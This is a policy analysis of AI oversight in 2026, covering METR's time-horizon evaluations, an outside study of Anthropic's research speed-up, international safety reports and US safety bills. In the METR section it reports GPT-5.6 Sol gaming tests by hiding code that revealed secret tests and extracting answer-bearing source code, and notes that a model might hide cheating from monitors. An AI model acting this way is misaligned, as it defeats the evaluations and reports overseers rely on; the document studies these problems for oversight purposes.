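METR is best known for the time horizon, which its researchers introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR pays experts in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks against the clock, then has the model try each task six times and fits a curve to the results. The curve has roughly this form:

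chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the model's time horizon and *k* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. A model with a two-hour horizon and a *k* of 1 has a 50% chance of succeeding on a two-hour task, 80% on a half-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task.

The time-horizon figure describes the difficulty of the task, though people often misread it as the time a model can work alone. Models usually finish several times faster than a person would. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists other limits. The experts are new to each task, so "two hours" means two hours for a new freelancer, and someone who already knows the project might need much less. The tasks also have clear goals that a computer can check, and models do worse on messier work.

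METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model. The thousand or so runs could in theory finish in a day, but things break and staff have to check for cheating. METR doesn't promise to cover every release, and in mid-August 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a result.

How quickly evaluators publish results depends largely on the developer. OpenAI gave METR early access to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and METR published its findings on 19 November 2025, the day the model came out. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, and METR added it to its chart eleven weeks later, on 3 February 2026.

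### When the hard tasks run out

In January 2026 METR enlarged its test from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The larger test was adequate for about three months. On 8 May METR estimated that the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours", with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. The Decoder noted that this was the first model to reach the range in which METR calls its measurements unreliable.

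Five tasks are too few to compare models reliably. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of solving each task and a better model has an 80% chance. The first would solve 2.5 on average and the second 4, but the weaker model would still tie with or beat the stronger one by luck about 24% of the time. With 50 such tasks, that would happen less than once in a thousand comparisons. If a model solves all five, its ability is even harder to estimate, because the test doesn't show where it would start to fail.

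Repeating the same five tasks doesn't help much. METR found that on tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third and always failed at another third, so repeat attempts often add no information. Testers need more tasks, and long tasks are expensive. If three experts each did 50 tasks of 16 hours, the timing alone would take 2,400 hours, more than one person's working year. The journalist Timothy B. Lee had warned on 2 April, in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, that METR's chart might soon be obsolete.

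METR's entry is also labeled "early". If this means the early version that Epoch AI described, the figure understates the capabilities of the stronger model that Project Glasswing's partners were already using.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

In June, OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol before its general release, including a version without safeguards and the model's unedited reasoning. METR (2026) detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

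METR's result depends almost entirely on how it counts these attempts.

| How METR scores a cheating attempt | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By leaving it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the test can measure |

METR doesn't consider any of these measurements robust. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Excluding these attempts removes several of the longest tasks, which carry the most information.

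METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied. That is a reasonable guess, but an outside evaluator that relies on the developer's own scores no longer provides much of a check on them.

METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was crude. OpenAI's internal monitoring had caught it and the company had told METR, so METR thought the monitoring would probably catch something worse too. By the same reasoning, less cheating in the next model would be hard to interpret, because the model could be more honest or better at hiding its cheating. METR says testing before release can't establish which. To find out, evaluators would need to see how the company trains and monitors its models.

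METR has also had trouble measuring how AI affects programmers' speed. In 2025 it ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers did some of their work with AI and some without, and found that AI slowed them down. When METR repeated the trial with newer models, AI seemed to speed programmers up, but some refused to take part or kept certain work out of the study. The raw data therefore probably understated the gain, and METR now calls the method unreliable.

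### Too few evaluators, and who pays them

METR has struggled to hire even when it had the money, because AI companies, AISI, CAISI, the AI Office and California all compete for people with the same skills. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *The situation we are in*, quotes a statement that METR and groups like it feel "woefully under-resourced". They can't build tests fast enough, read every safety claim developers make, or carry out all the assessments that companies and governments request. The proposal to place evaluators inside the companies would require even more of these people.

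Evaluators depend on others for money and access to models. Donors fund METR, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it free use of their models, which it needs for research as well as for tests. A company that disliked a report could withdraw that access. Epoch AI has had a closer tie to OpenAI, which paid it to build FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and could see most of the problems and answers. Epoch AI disclosed this only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the set. AISI and CAISI are funded by taxpayers, so they don't depend on the companies for money, but they are still exposed to political influence, as CAISI found.

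I would worry less about the money than about access.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations since March 2023. METR did 12 of them in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic, and the other three cover Chinese models that anyone could download.

Access also comes with conditions. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and press office had to approve what METR published. METR says they checked only for confidential material and that its conclusions did not change. But OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion that relied on private information. METR said its work "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight".

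Outside reviewers can find problems in a developer's risk assessment. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic assessed how close its models were to automating research. Most of its tests had become too easy, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", and thought the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion.

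### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

In August 2026 METR began studying how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Anthropic gave METR internal data from 12 August to 29 October, including test scores for unreleased models, computing budgets and staff numbers, and METR interviewed about 15 employees. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

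On 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

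METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the current speed-up. It guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of it, mostly by assisting human researchers. Employees who used the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, but METR gave that figure little weight, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The figure came from quick Slack polls, and a programmer who works faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

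The index covers well-defined tasks that are easy to grade, so it may exaggerate progress on ordinary work. The estimate also depends on the baseline. When METR included models from every developer, the speed-up fell to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's older scores were too low.

### What public releases could not show

In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. In the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models the company had not released.

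Anthropic finished training three of the unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Mowshowitz points out that without them, one could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is small compared with the uncertainty in either number. The unreleased models matter more because they show that the faster pace had continued.

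Outsiders also can't tell from public releases whether a score rose because a company bought more chips, hired more people or used AI to do the research. The cause matters because extra chips cost money and take time to install, whereas AI that speeds up AI research could make the next speed-up larger. METR saw no obstacle that would clearly stop this within 12 months, though it had changed its mind about the obstacles several times during the study.

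In August, Anthropic said in a public report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, it said it was plausible that the company had passed that mark, according to Markus Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to Scripps News.

The public has to take much of METR's study on trust as well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to say that it had seen more, and to flag any conclusion that depended on the removed evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the study harder to check. He defended them in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic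 Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

That is a fair reason to keep the details from rivals but a poor one to keep them from CAISI or AISI, which already handle unreleased models in confidence and could check METR's reasoning against the full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may have welcomed a finding that alarmed others.

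A study like this goes out of date more slowly than a test of one model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 four days after METR published, and the release did not invalidate METR's estimate of the company's pace. But the study covers only Anthropic, which volunteered. No outside group has published a comparable study of OpenAI or Google.

### The International AI Safety Report

Few ministers read METR's evaluations. They are more likely to see the evidence in a summary such as the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit in Britain. Bengio's panel writes the report, which describes the research without recommending policies. METR's chart is one of the report's key references, according to *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, so gaps in METR's measurements carry over into the report.

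The first International AI Safety Report was already behind when it came out in January 2025. Writing ended on 5 December 2024. Later that month, OpenAI announced test results for o3 that were far better than those of earlier models, and the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, had to add a note about them before publication.

By autumn 2025, the authors had decided that one report a year was not enough, so they issued a short update on capabilities in October and another on safeguards in November. Bengio and two colleagues, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, explained the decision in "AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track", an article listed in Transformer's *A deal not worth making*.

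The second full edition appeared on 3 February 2026 and covered evidence up to about December. The next day, METR published its measurement of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December. The highest time horizon METR had published by the end of 2025 was just under five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. By 8 May, the figure for Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. A minister who relied on the February edition in May would have had the trend roughly right but underestimated the current time horizon by a factor of three or more.

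METR measured Gemini 3 Pro eleven weeks after its release, and the report came out about two months after the last evidence it included. With both delays, a finding can be more than four months old when the report appears and well over a year old by the time the next edition replaces it.

Parts of the report stay useful much longer than its figures. Its warning that models increasingly recognise tests has held up, and AISI's experience with Mythos 5.2 made it look stronger. Officials can use the annual edition to learn how the risks work and what kinds of evidence to distrust, but they need the interim updates or the evaluators themselves to find out what current models can do.

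### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, with the United States voting against. Like Bengio's group, the panel summarises existing research and doesn't prescribe policy. Its remit is wider, covering AI's social and economic effects. It also has members from many countries that have no frontier developer or testing institute.

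The panel had less than five months to prepare its first report for a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026. Any text ready by then could hardly have drawn on independent tests of the latest frontier models, because Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5 only on 9 June and METR's inconclusive results for GPT-5.6 Sol came out on 26 June. Two months after the meeting, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. At the pace of autumn 2026, the four largest American developers would release about 60 models between annual reports.

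A late summary is still much better than none for a government without its own testers. The panel can also give that government an assessment of the evidence by people its own diplomats helped to appoint, which it can't get from METR.

### Acting before the evidence is in

Faster reports would ease the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting early on weak evidence and waiting too long for strong evidence, but they would not remove it. The International AI Safety Report treats it as a problem for policy in general, but the right moment to act differs from one measure to another. A simple rule from decision theory shows why:

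act if the probability of harm > cost of the measure / harm it would prevent

Suppose an attack with a new model would do £100 million of damage to hospitals. Warning the hospitals and speeding up their repairs would cost £1 million and prevent the damage, so it is worth doing if the chance of an attack is above 1%. Keeping the model off the market for three months would cost £60 million in lost use, so the chance would have to be above 60%. Weak evidence is often enough to justify the warning and repairs, but seldom enough to justify the delay. Real costs and probabilities are far less certain than these, and a measure that is hard to reverse should require a higher chance of attack than its cost alone suggests.

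Waiting for better evidence makes sense only if it could change the decision and would arrive in time. Epoch AI needed nine weeks to review the evidence on Mythos Preview. AISI found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, so for some decisions a government could have waited nine weeks, but not until the next annual report.

Governments can also decide in advance which test result will trigger which measure, so they don't have to argue about it after each release. This works only if the test is precise enough to show whether a model has crossed the threshold. A trigger set at a 40-hour time horizon would have been useless in May, because 40 hours was inside METR's confidence interval for Mythos Preview.

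## The US Congress

Congress could give CAISI the money and legal powers it lacks and make the White House's voluntary reviews compulsory for every developer in the country. In April 2026, two House members began drafting a bill to require safety testing. Eight months later, the House had not voted on it, and one of the two members had not agreed to the latest version.

### From a warning to a bill

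Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, read in April that Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for the public. The Indian Express reports that during votes that day she crossed the House floor to talk to Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a master's degree in AI, and that the two quickly drafted a bill.

On 4 June, members of Congress published the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, a text they circulate for comment before introducing a bill. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) explains that the largest developers would have had to publish safety frameworks, pay for outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents. But the 269-page draft also covered research funding, teacher training and cybersecurity. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that it would have gone to as many as eight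 House committees if members had filed it as one bill.

Lawmakers split the draft into separate bills, and the House Science Committee approved 11 of them in July. The rules on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and Obernolte introduced on 23 July with four co-sponsors, two from each party. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, said seven weeks from draft to bill was fast for Congress on any subject.

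Progress then slowed. In September, Obernolte still hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version, which Obernolte had not signed.

| Date (2026) | Step | Days since Mythos Preview | Main frontier models released since the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | 0 | |
| 4 June | Great American AI Act (draft) | 58 | Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8; GPT-5.5 |
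| 23 July | FRONTIER Act introduced | 107 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5; GPT-5.6 |
| 19 November | Summary of the revised FRONTIER Act | 226 | Claude Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2; GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol; Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 4 Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon; Grok 4.7; Muse Spark 1.3; Mistral Large 4 |

Most of these releases gave the sponsors no reason to change their text. The FRONTIER Act covers any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so they did not need to add a clause for GPT-6.2. The revision seems to respond to other events. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the revision would widen incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build their successors. OpenAI had admitted responsibility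 for the Hugging Face breach only two days before the sponsors introduced the bill, and evidence about automated AI research built up through the autumn.

### Which obstacles are about knowledge

Trahan told The Indian Express that few of her colleagues had felt the same urgency. Most of the obstacles to the bill had little to do with understanding AI, though some colleagues found the subject too technical.

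| Obstacle | What it did | Is it about knowledge? |
|---|---|---|
| Few members with technical training | Some wanted to put off a complicated subject | Yes |
| Committee jurisdiction | Up to eight committees had a claim on the draft | No |
| Election calendar | The House left in mid-September until after the vote on 3 November | No |
| Lobbying | Companies and trade groups pressed for weaker terms | Partly, since members without experts depend on lobbyists' explanations |
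| State law | Members disagreed about overriding it | No |
| The president's veto | Some hesitated to regulate an industry that Trump wanted left alone | No |
| Spending ceiling | It held proposed CAISI funding to $20 million | No, but it limits what Congress can learn from CAISI |

The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, said on 13 September that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) noted that the House had only the week of 14 September to act before its election break. The break alone delayed action by about two months. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI released eight models between that week and the election.

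Lobbyists wanted different things. NetChoice, a technology trade group, objected that audits and data sharing could expose companies' trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Anthropic wanted a federal law but circulated its own draft, which leaked in October. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), Shakeel Hashim, editor of the newsletter Transformer, judged the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and thought it might make blocking a dangerous model even harder. A member of Congress with no technical staff would have had trouble seeing that from the text.

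The dispute over state law did the most damage to the partnership between Trahan and Obernolte. For three years, the June draft would have displaced state rules on how companies develop AI models, including the main parts of California's SB 53. Trade unions and consumer groups objected. So did a group of House members that included Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had led an AI task force with Obernolte. They said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", as Hendrix reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal safety framework anyone had proposed, but thought that passing it as written would do more harm than good because it displaced so much state law.

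In July the sponsors narrowed the clause to three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's November summary reverses the clause and would let states keep any law stricter than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That change satisfies the bill's critics on the left but removes much of what the industry hoped to gain. Both sides understand the models well enough but disagree about who should make the rules.

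Congress first authorises an agency to spend up to a certain amount, then decides in a yearly appropriations bill how much the agency gets. According to Lori Trahan's office (2026), the June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, compared with about $15 million now, and let it pay experts more than the normal civil service scale.

Each appropriations subcommittee has a fixed total to divide. CAISI is funded from the same total as NASA and the FBI, so even a member convinced that CAISI needs much more money would have to cut something else to provide it. This limit held CAISI's proposed funding to $20 million, a fifth of what the draft would have authorised.

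Congress can move quickly when a harm is obvious and few people defend it. In January 2026, the Senate unanimously passed the DEFIANCE Act, on sexual images made with AI, after xAI's chatbot Grok had produced them in large numbers (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Frontier safety bills, by contrast, deal mostly with harms that haven't happened yet, and they impose costs on some of the country's most valuable companies.

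### How the bills deal with speed

By December, other bills were competing with FRONTIER. Three House members, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, outlined the SAFE AI Act on 19 November (Office of Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and published a draft text on 2 December. In the Senate, Democrat Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) finds that these two bills and FRONTIER would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee testing and let the government block dangerous models. All three would leave stricter state laws in place. The American AI Security Act handles delay differently.

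| Bill | Who tests | What can hold up a release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Failing government safety standards, or an order from the commerce secretary |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Lack of a licence, which every advanced model needs |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations that the government licenses | An emergency order |
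| American AI Security Act | The government, by a deadline | The review, but only until the deadline passes |

SAFE has the strongest powers. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill became law, but most other measures would start 18 months later. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem. At the pace of autumn 2026, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would release about 90 models in that time. If Congress passed the bill in July 2027, its main rules would begin in January 2029, the month President Trump's term ends.

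The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is hardly quicker, although its deadlines look shorter. The July text would give the government 180 days to write rules for licensing the independent organisations. The largest developers would then have up to a year from the first licence to hire a licensed organisation, which would have to report at least every six months. If everyone used the full time, the first report would arrive about two years after the bill became law, plus however long it took to issue the first licence.

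Agencies need some of this delay to hire people, consult on the rules and defend them against company lawsuits. The EU's scientific panel shows the problem with starting a law's duties before its experts start work. But the bills could start the simpler duties sooner, since a developer that already writes incident reports for California doesn't need 18 months to send a copy to the federal government.

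Once it was running, FRONTIER would cope fairly well with frequent releases because much of it applies to companies rather than individual models. The independent organisations would judge whether a developer's safeguards and management were adequate, so they would not need to start again with each release. Their assessments would also cover models the developer used only internally. The organisations could lose their licences if new technology made their methods obsolete. FRONTIER's approach is close to the entity-based regulation that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed.

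The July text also handles incidents better than SB 53. It lists "loss of control" of a model as a reportable incident even if no one is hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach within 72 hours.

In an emergency, the commerce secretary could suspend a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding and, on a full finding, for another 90 days, which could be renewed. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office adds that this would be the only way a federal official could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could demand a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order. The June export controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days and had no such procedure.

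SAFE is the first bill to deal directly with the speed of development. It would let CAISI require companies to limit "the rate of growth in capabilities" or what goes into developing a model, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

A limit on capabilities would be difficult to enforce with current tests. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating. A company accused of improving its models too fast could choose the measurement that suited it. Limits on inputs such as computing power would be easier to check, but CAISI would have to keep tightening them because better training methods get more out of the same chips.

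Under the American AI Security Act, a developer may deploy its model if the government misses its review deadline. This protects companies from months of delay and gives officials a reason to finish on time. But the agency is most likely to be late when several developers release models at once, as in late September 2026, and some of those models would then be released unreviewed. A president or Congress that disliked the law could also weaken it without repealing it, by leaving the agency short of staff.

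A licensing rule such as MONITOR's has the opposite effect, because a model normally has to wait if the regulator is late. Developers would then have a strong interest in a well-funded regulator larger than CAISI, and they have more influence over appropriations than safety campaigners do. The deadline rule would be safer if the agency could extend its review of models that showed a large jump in its first tests.

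The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes a more drastic solution. Under bills that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced in September, companies would have to stop developing advanced AI until a new federal department was fully staffed and had written its rules. The companies would bear the whole burden of any government delay, including a delay by Congress in funding the department.

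### Where Congress gets its expertise

Some of the bills contain mistakes that technically trained staff might have caught. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced on the same day as FRONTIER, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. Its rules would be due within 90 days, much sooner than under the other bills. But it would cover a system only if the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If each new model counts as a separate system, a company could replace each one before the act covered it.

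The same bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to outsiders, but the breach that made it urgent began during a test and involved an unreleased model.

A less obvious flaw in FRONTIER is that its regulator could raise the computing threshold as chips became cheaper, but could not lower it. Until Congress amended the law, it would not cover a smaller model whose abilities came from better training, as o1-mini's did in 2024.

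Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to advise it on technology, and abolished it in 1995, when a new Republican majority cut spending. By then the office had about 140 permanent staff and a budget of just over $20 million. Its experts wrote long studies of subjects such as nuclear waste and computer security, and set out options for legislators without recommending one.

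Three main sources of advice remain:

- The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, has had a science and technology team since 2019, with more than 100 staff. It writes technology assessments much like OTA's and two-page briefings on new subjects.
- The Congressional Research Service (CRS) has about 600 employees for all of Congress's subjects, from farming to defence. They answer members' questions, often within days, and explain existing law.
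- Fellowship schemes such as TechCongress place engineers and scientists in congressional offices, usually for about a year.

A member of the House can employ at most 18 permanent staff, who also handle constituents' problems, so a fellow may be the only person in the office who has trained an AI model. Fellows leave just as they have learned how Congress works. Charities and scientific societies pay many of them, which saves Congress money and gives donors some influence over which subjects get expert attention.

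Reviving OTA would help Congress more with designing laws than with following releases. OTA's full assessments often took over a year, so one that began when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview would probably have appeared in late 2027. The GAO's short briefings and quick answers from CRS better suit the pace of releases, but neither body tests frontier models. Congress depends for testing on CAISI, which the White House told to stop publishing, or on developers and the evaluators they give access to their models.

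In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Lau and colleagues report that it plans to respond rapidly to AI incidents, drawing on members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies. This could give legislators an explanation of an incident within days, although part of it would come from people in industry.

### What the November election changed

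Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In an exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres strongly influenced their vote. From January, Democrats will choose which bills get hearings and will be able to use subpoenas to compel testimony and documents. Congress could then demand OpenAI's incident records or the unpublished testing framework without passing a law. Lieu, whose objections helped to defeat the June draft's clause on state law, will join the House leadership.

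The Democrats still can't make law alone. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, so at least four Republicans would have to join them. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, which is 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. That would require up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

No frontier safety bill has reached Trump. In September he called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that he has resisted anything that might hinder the industry, though the accord he signed with six companies left room for later regulation.

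SAFE's only Republican sponsor therefore matters for more than her one vote, and Trahan took a risk by publishing her revision without Obernolte. Trahan may win over Democrats who disliked the old clause on state law. But if Obernolte does not join her, she will have to find other Republicans without the help of the one his colleagues trusted on AI.

Committee jurisdiction could cause problems again. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, had not ruled out a special House committee on AI. Some incoming committee chairs lobbied against it in November to protect their own jurisdiction, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. A single committee could have considered the whole June draft, which might have made it unnecessary to split the draft up.

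Every bill that hasn't passed expires when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors have to introduce it again. Lieu wants to pass his Kill Switch Act in the "lame duck" session between the election and the start of the new Congress. House leaders of both parties have backed adding limits on chip exports to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. FRONTIER's sponsors will probably have to start again in January, with another committee referral and more hearings.

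## What the public knows and how it learns

The politicians who oversee AI answer to voters, so oversight depends partly on what voters know. To choose between candidates, voters need a rough idea of what the best models can do, how dangerous that is and what each candidate would do about it. They don't need details such as Gemini 4 Neon's score of 61 on the Intelligence Index, but they do need to notice when something has changed enough to affect their vote.

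Surveys often fail to distinguish between people's use of AI, their opinions about it, and their knowledge of what current models can do. Pollsters regularly ask about use and opinions but seldom test knowledge.

About half of American adults use chatbots and roughly one in four use them daily, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults in February. In Britain, YouGov's *One in nine Britons who use AI for factfinding* found that 38% of people never use AI for leisure, work or study. TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* reports that 76% of British non-users had an unfavourable view of AI companies, compared with 34% of daily users. The gap may exist because using AI improves people's opinion of it, or because people who dislike AI avoid it.

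### Most Americans think AI is moving too fast

After the November 2026 election, the podcast host Wiblin said that 67% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. He did not name a pollster, and none of the six polls below found exactly 67%, though several came close.

RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Fox News poll from January, and Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a poll from February. YouGov asked about the pace of AI development for The Economist in early May (*Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast*, 2026) and at the end of the month (*More expect artificial intelligence (AI) to affect economy negatively than positively*, 2026), and asked again in July. Labow's *Most adults think AI is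 developing too fast* (2026) presents a September poll by AP and the research centre NORC, and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) gives that poll's figures.

| Poll (2026) | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Too fast, leaving out people who gave none of these answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | 59% | 33% | 6% | 60% | RealClearPolling |
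| Pew, 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 75% | Pew Research Center |
| Economist/YouGov, 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% | 71% | YouGov |
| Economist/YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% | 74% | YouGov |
| Economist/YouGov, 25–27 July | 63% | 24% | 2% | 71% | YouGov |
| AP-NORC, September | 64% | 27% | 8% | 65% | Los Angeles Times |

The AP-NORC poll also contains a 67%, but that is the share of adults who disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI.

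The drop in YouGov's result from 71% to 65% within three weeks in May disappears once undecided respondents are left out. The early poll apparently had no "not sure" option. Results from different pollsters are also hard to compare because their wording and samples differ. YouGov's own figures hardly moved between May and late July, even though its July poll began four days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Americans were already worried before the breach, so their answers to this question can't show whether they noticed it.

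The answers also give politicians little guidance. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September survey of 2,051 adults, found that people wanted to slow AI down without stopping it, but most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. A government could do both only if China slowed down too.

Many people's worries about AI differ from the risks government testers look for. Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025) found that 57% of adults rated the risks to society as high. Of this group, 27% said their main reason was that AI erodes human abilities and relationships, and 18% mentioned its effect on accurate information. Another 17% doubted that people could control it, which is closer to what CAISI and AISI study.

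### What the exit poll measured

In an exit poll from NBC News, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* breaks this down into 23% who said "crucial" and 33% who said "major". Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites the 56% figure without naming the pollster.

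Reports differ on what NBC asked. Nazzaro and Frazin mention only data centres, but Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, citing the news service Stateline, says the question covered AI and data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports a similar result for "AI data centers". NBC and CBS have shared exit-poll interviews in past elections, so the CBS result may not be independent confirmation.

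The wording matters because people can oppose a data centre without having any view on frontier models. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65% of whom opposed data centres in their communities. Asked why, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% noise and other effects on their quality of life, and 10% utility bills, while 13% expressed broad distrust of AI and its industry. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* calls data centres a "convenient proxy" for larger debates about the future.

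In November, voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures restricting data centre construction, which shows that the public can oversee the parts of AI it can notice. Residents can hear a data centre and may blame it for a higher electricity bill, but they get no such warning when a model becomes better at hacking.

### Tests of knowledge

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research gave 2,301 American adults a short factual test. Mishra (2026) analysed the answers in *How do people think AI works?*. Most (86%) knew that chatbots write text, and 39% knew that AI systems learn to write from huge amounts of it. Only 28% chose the correct answer that a chatbot guesses which words should come next, while 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database. Regular users did no better, with 27% choosing the correct answer.

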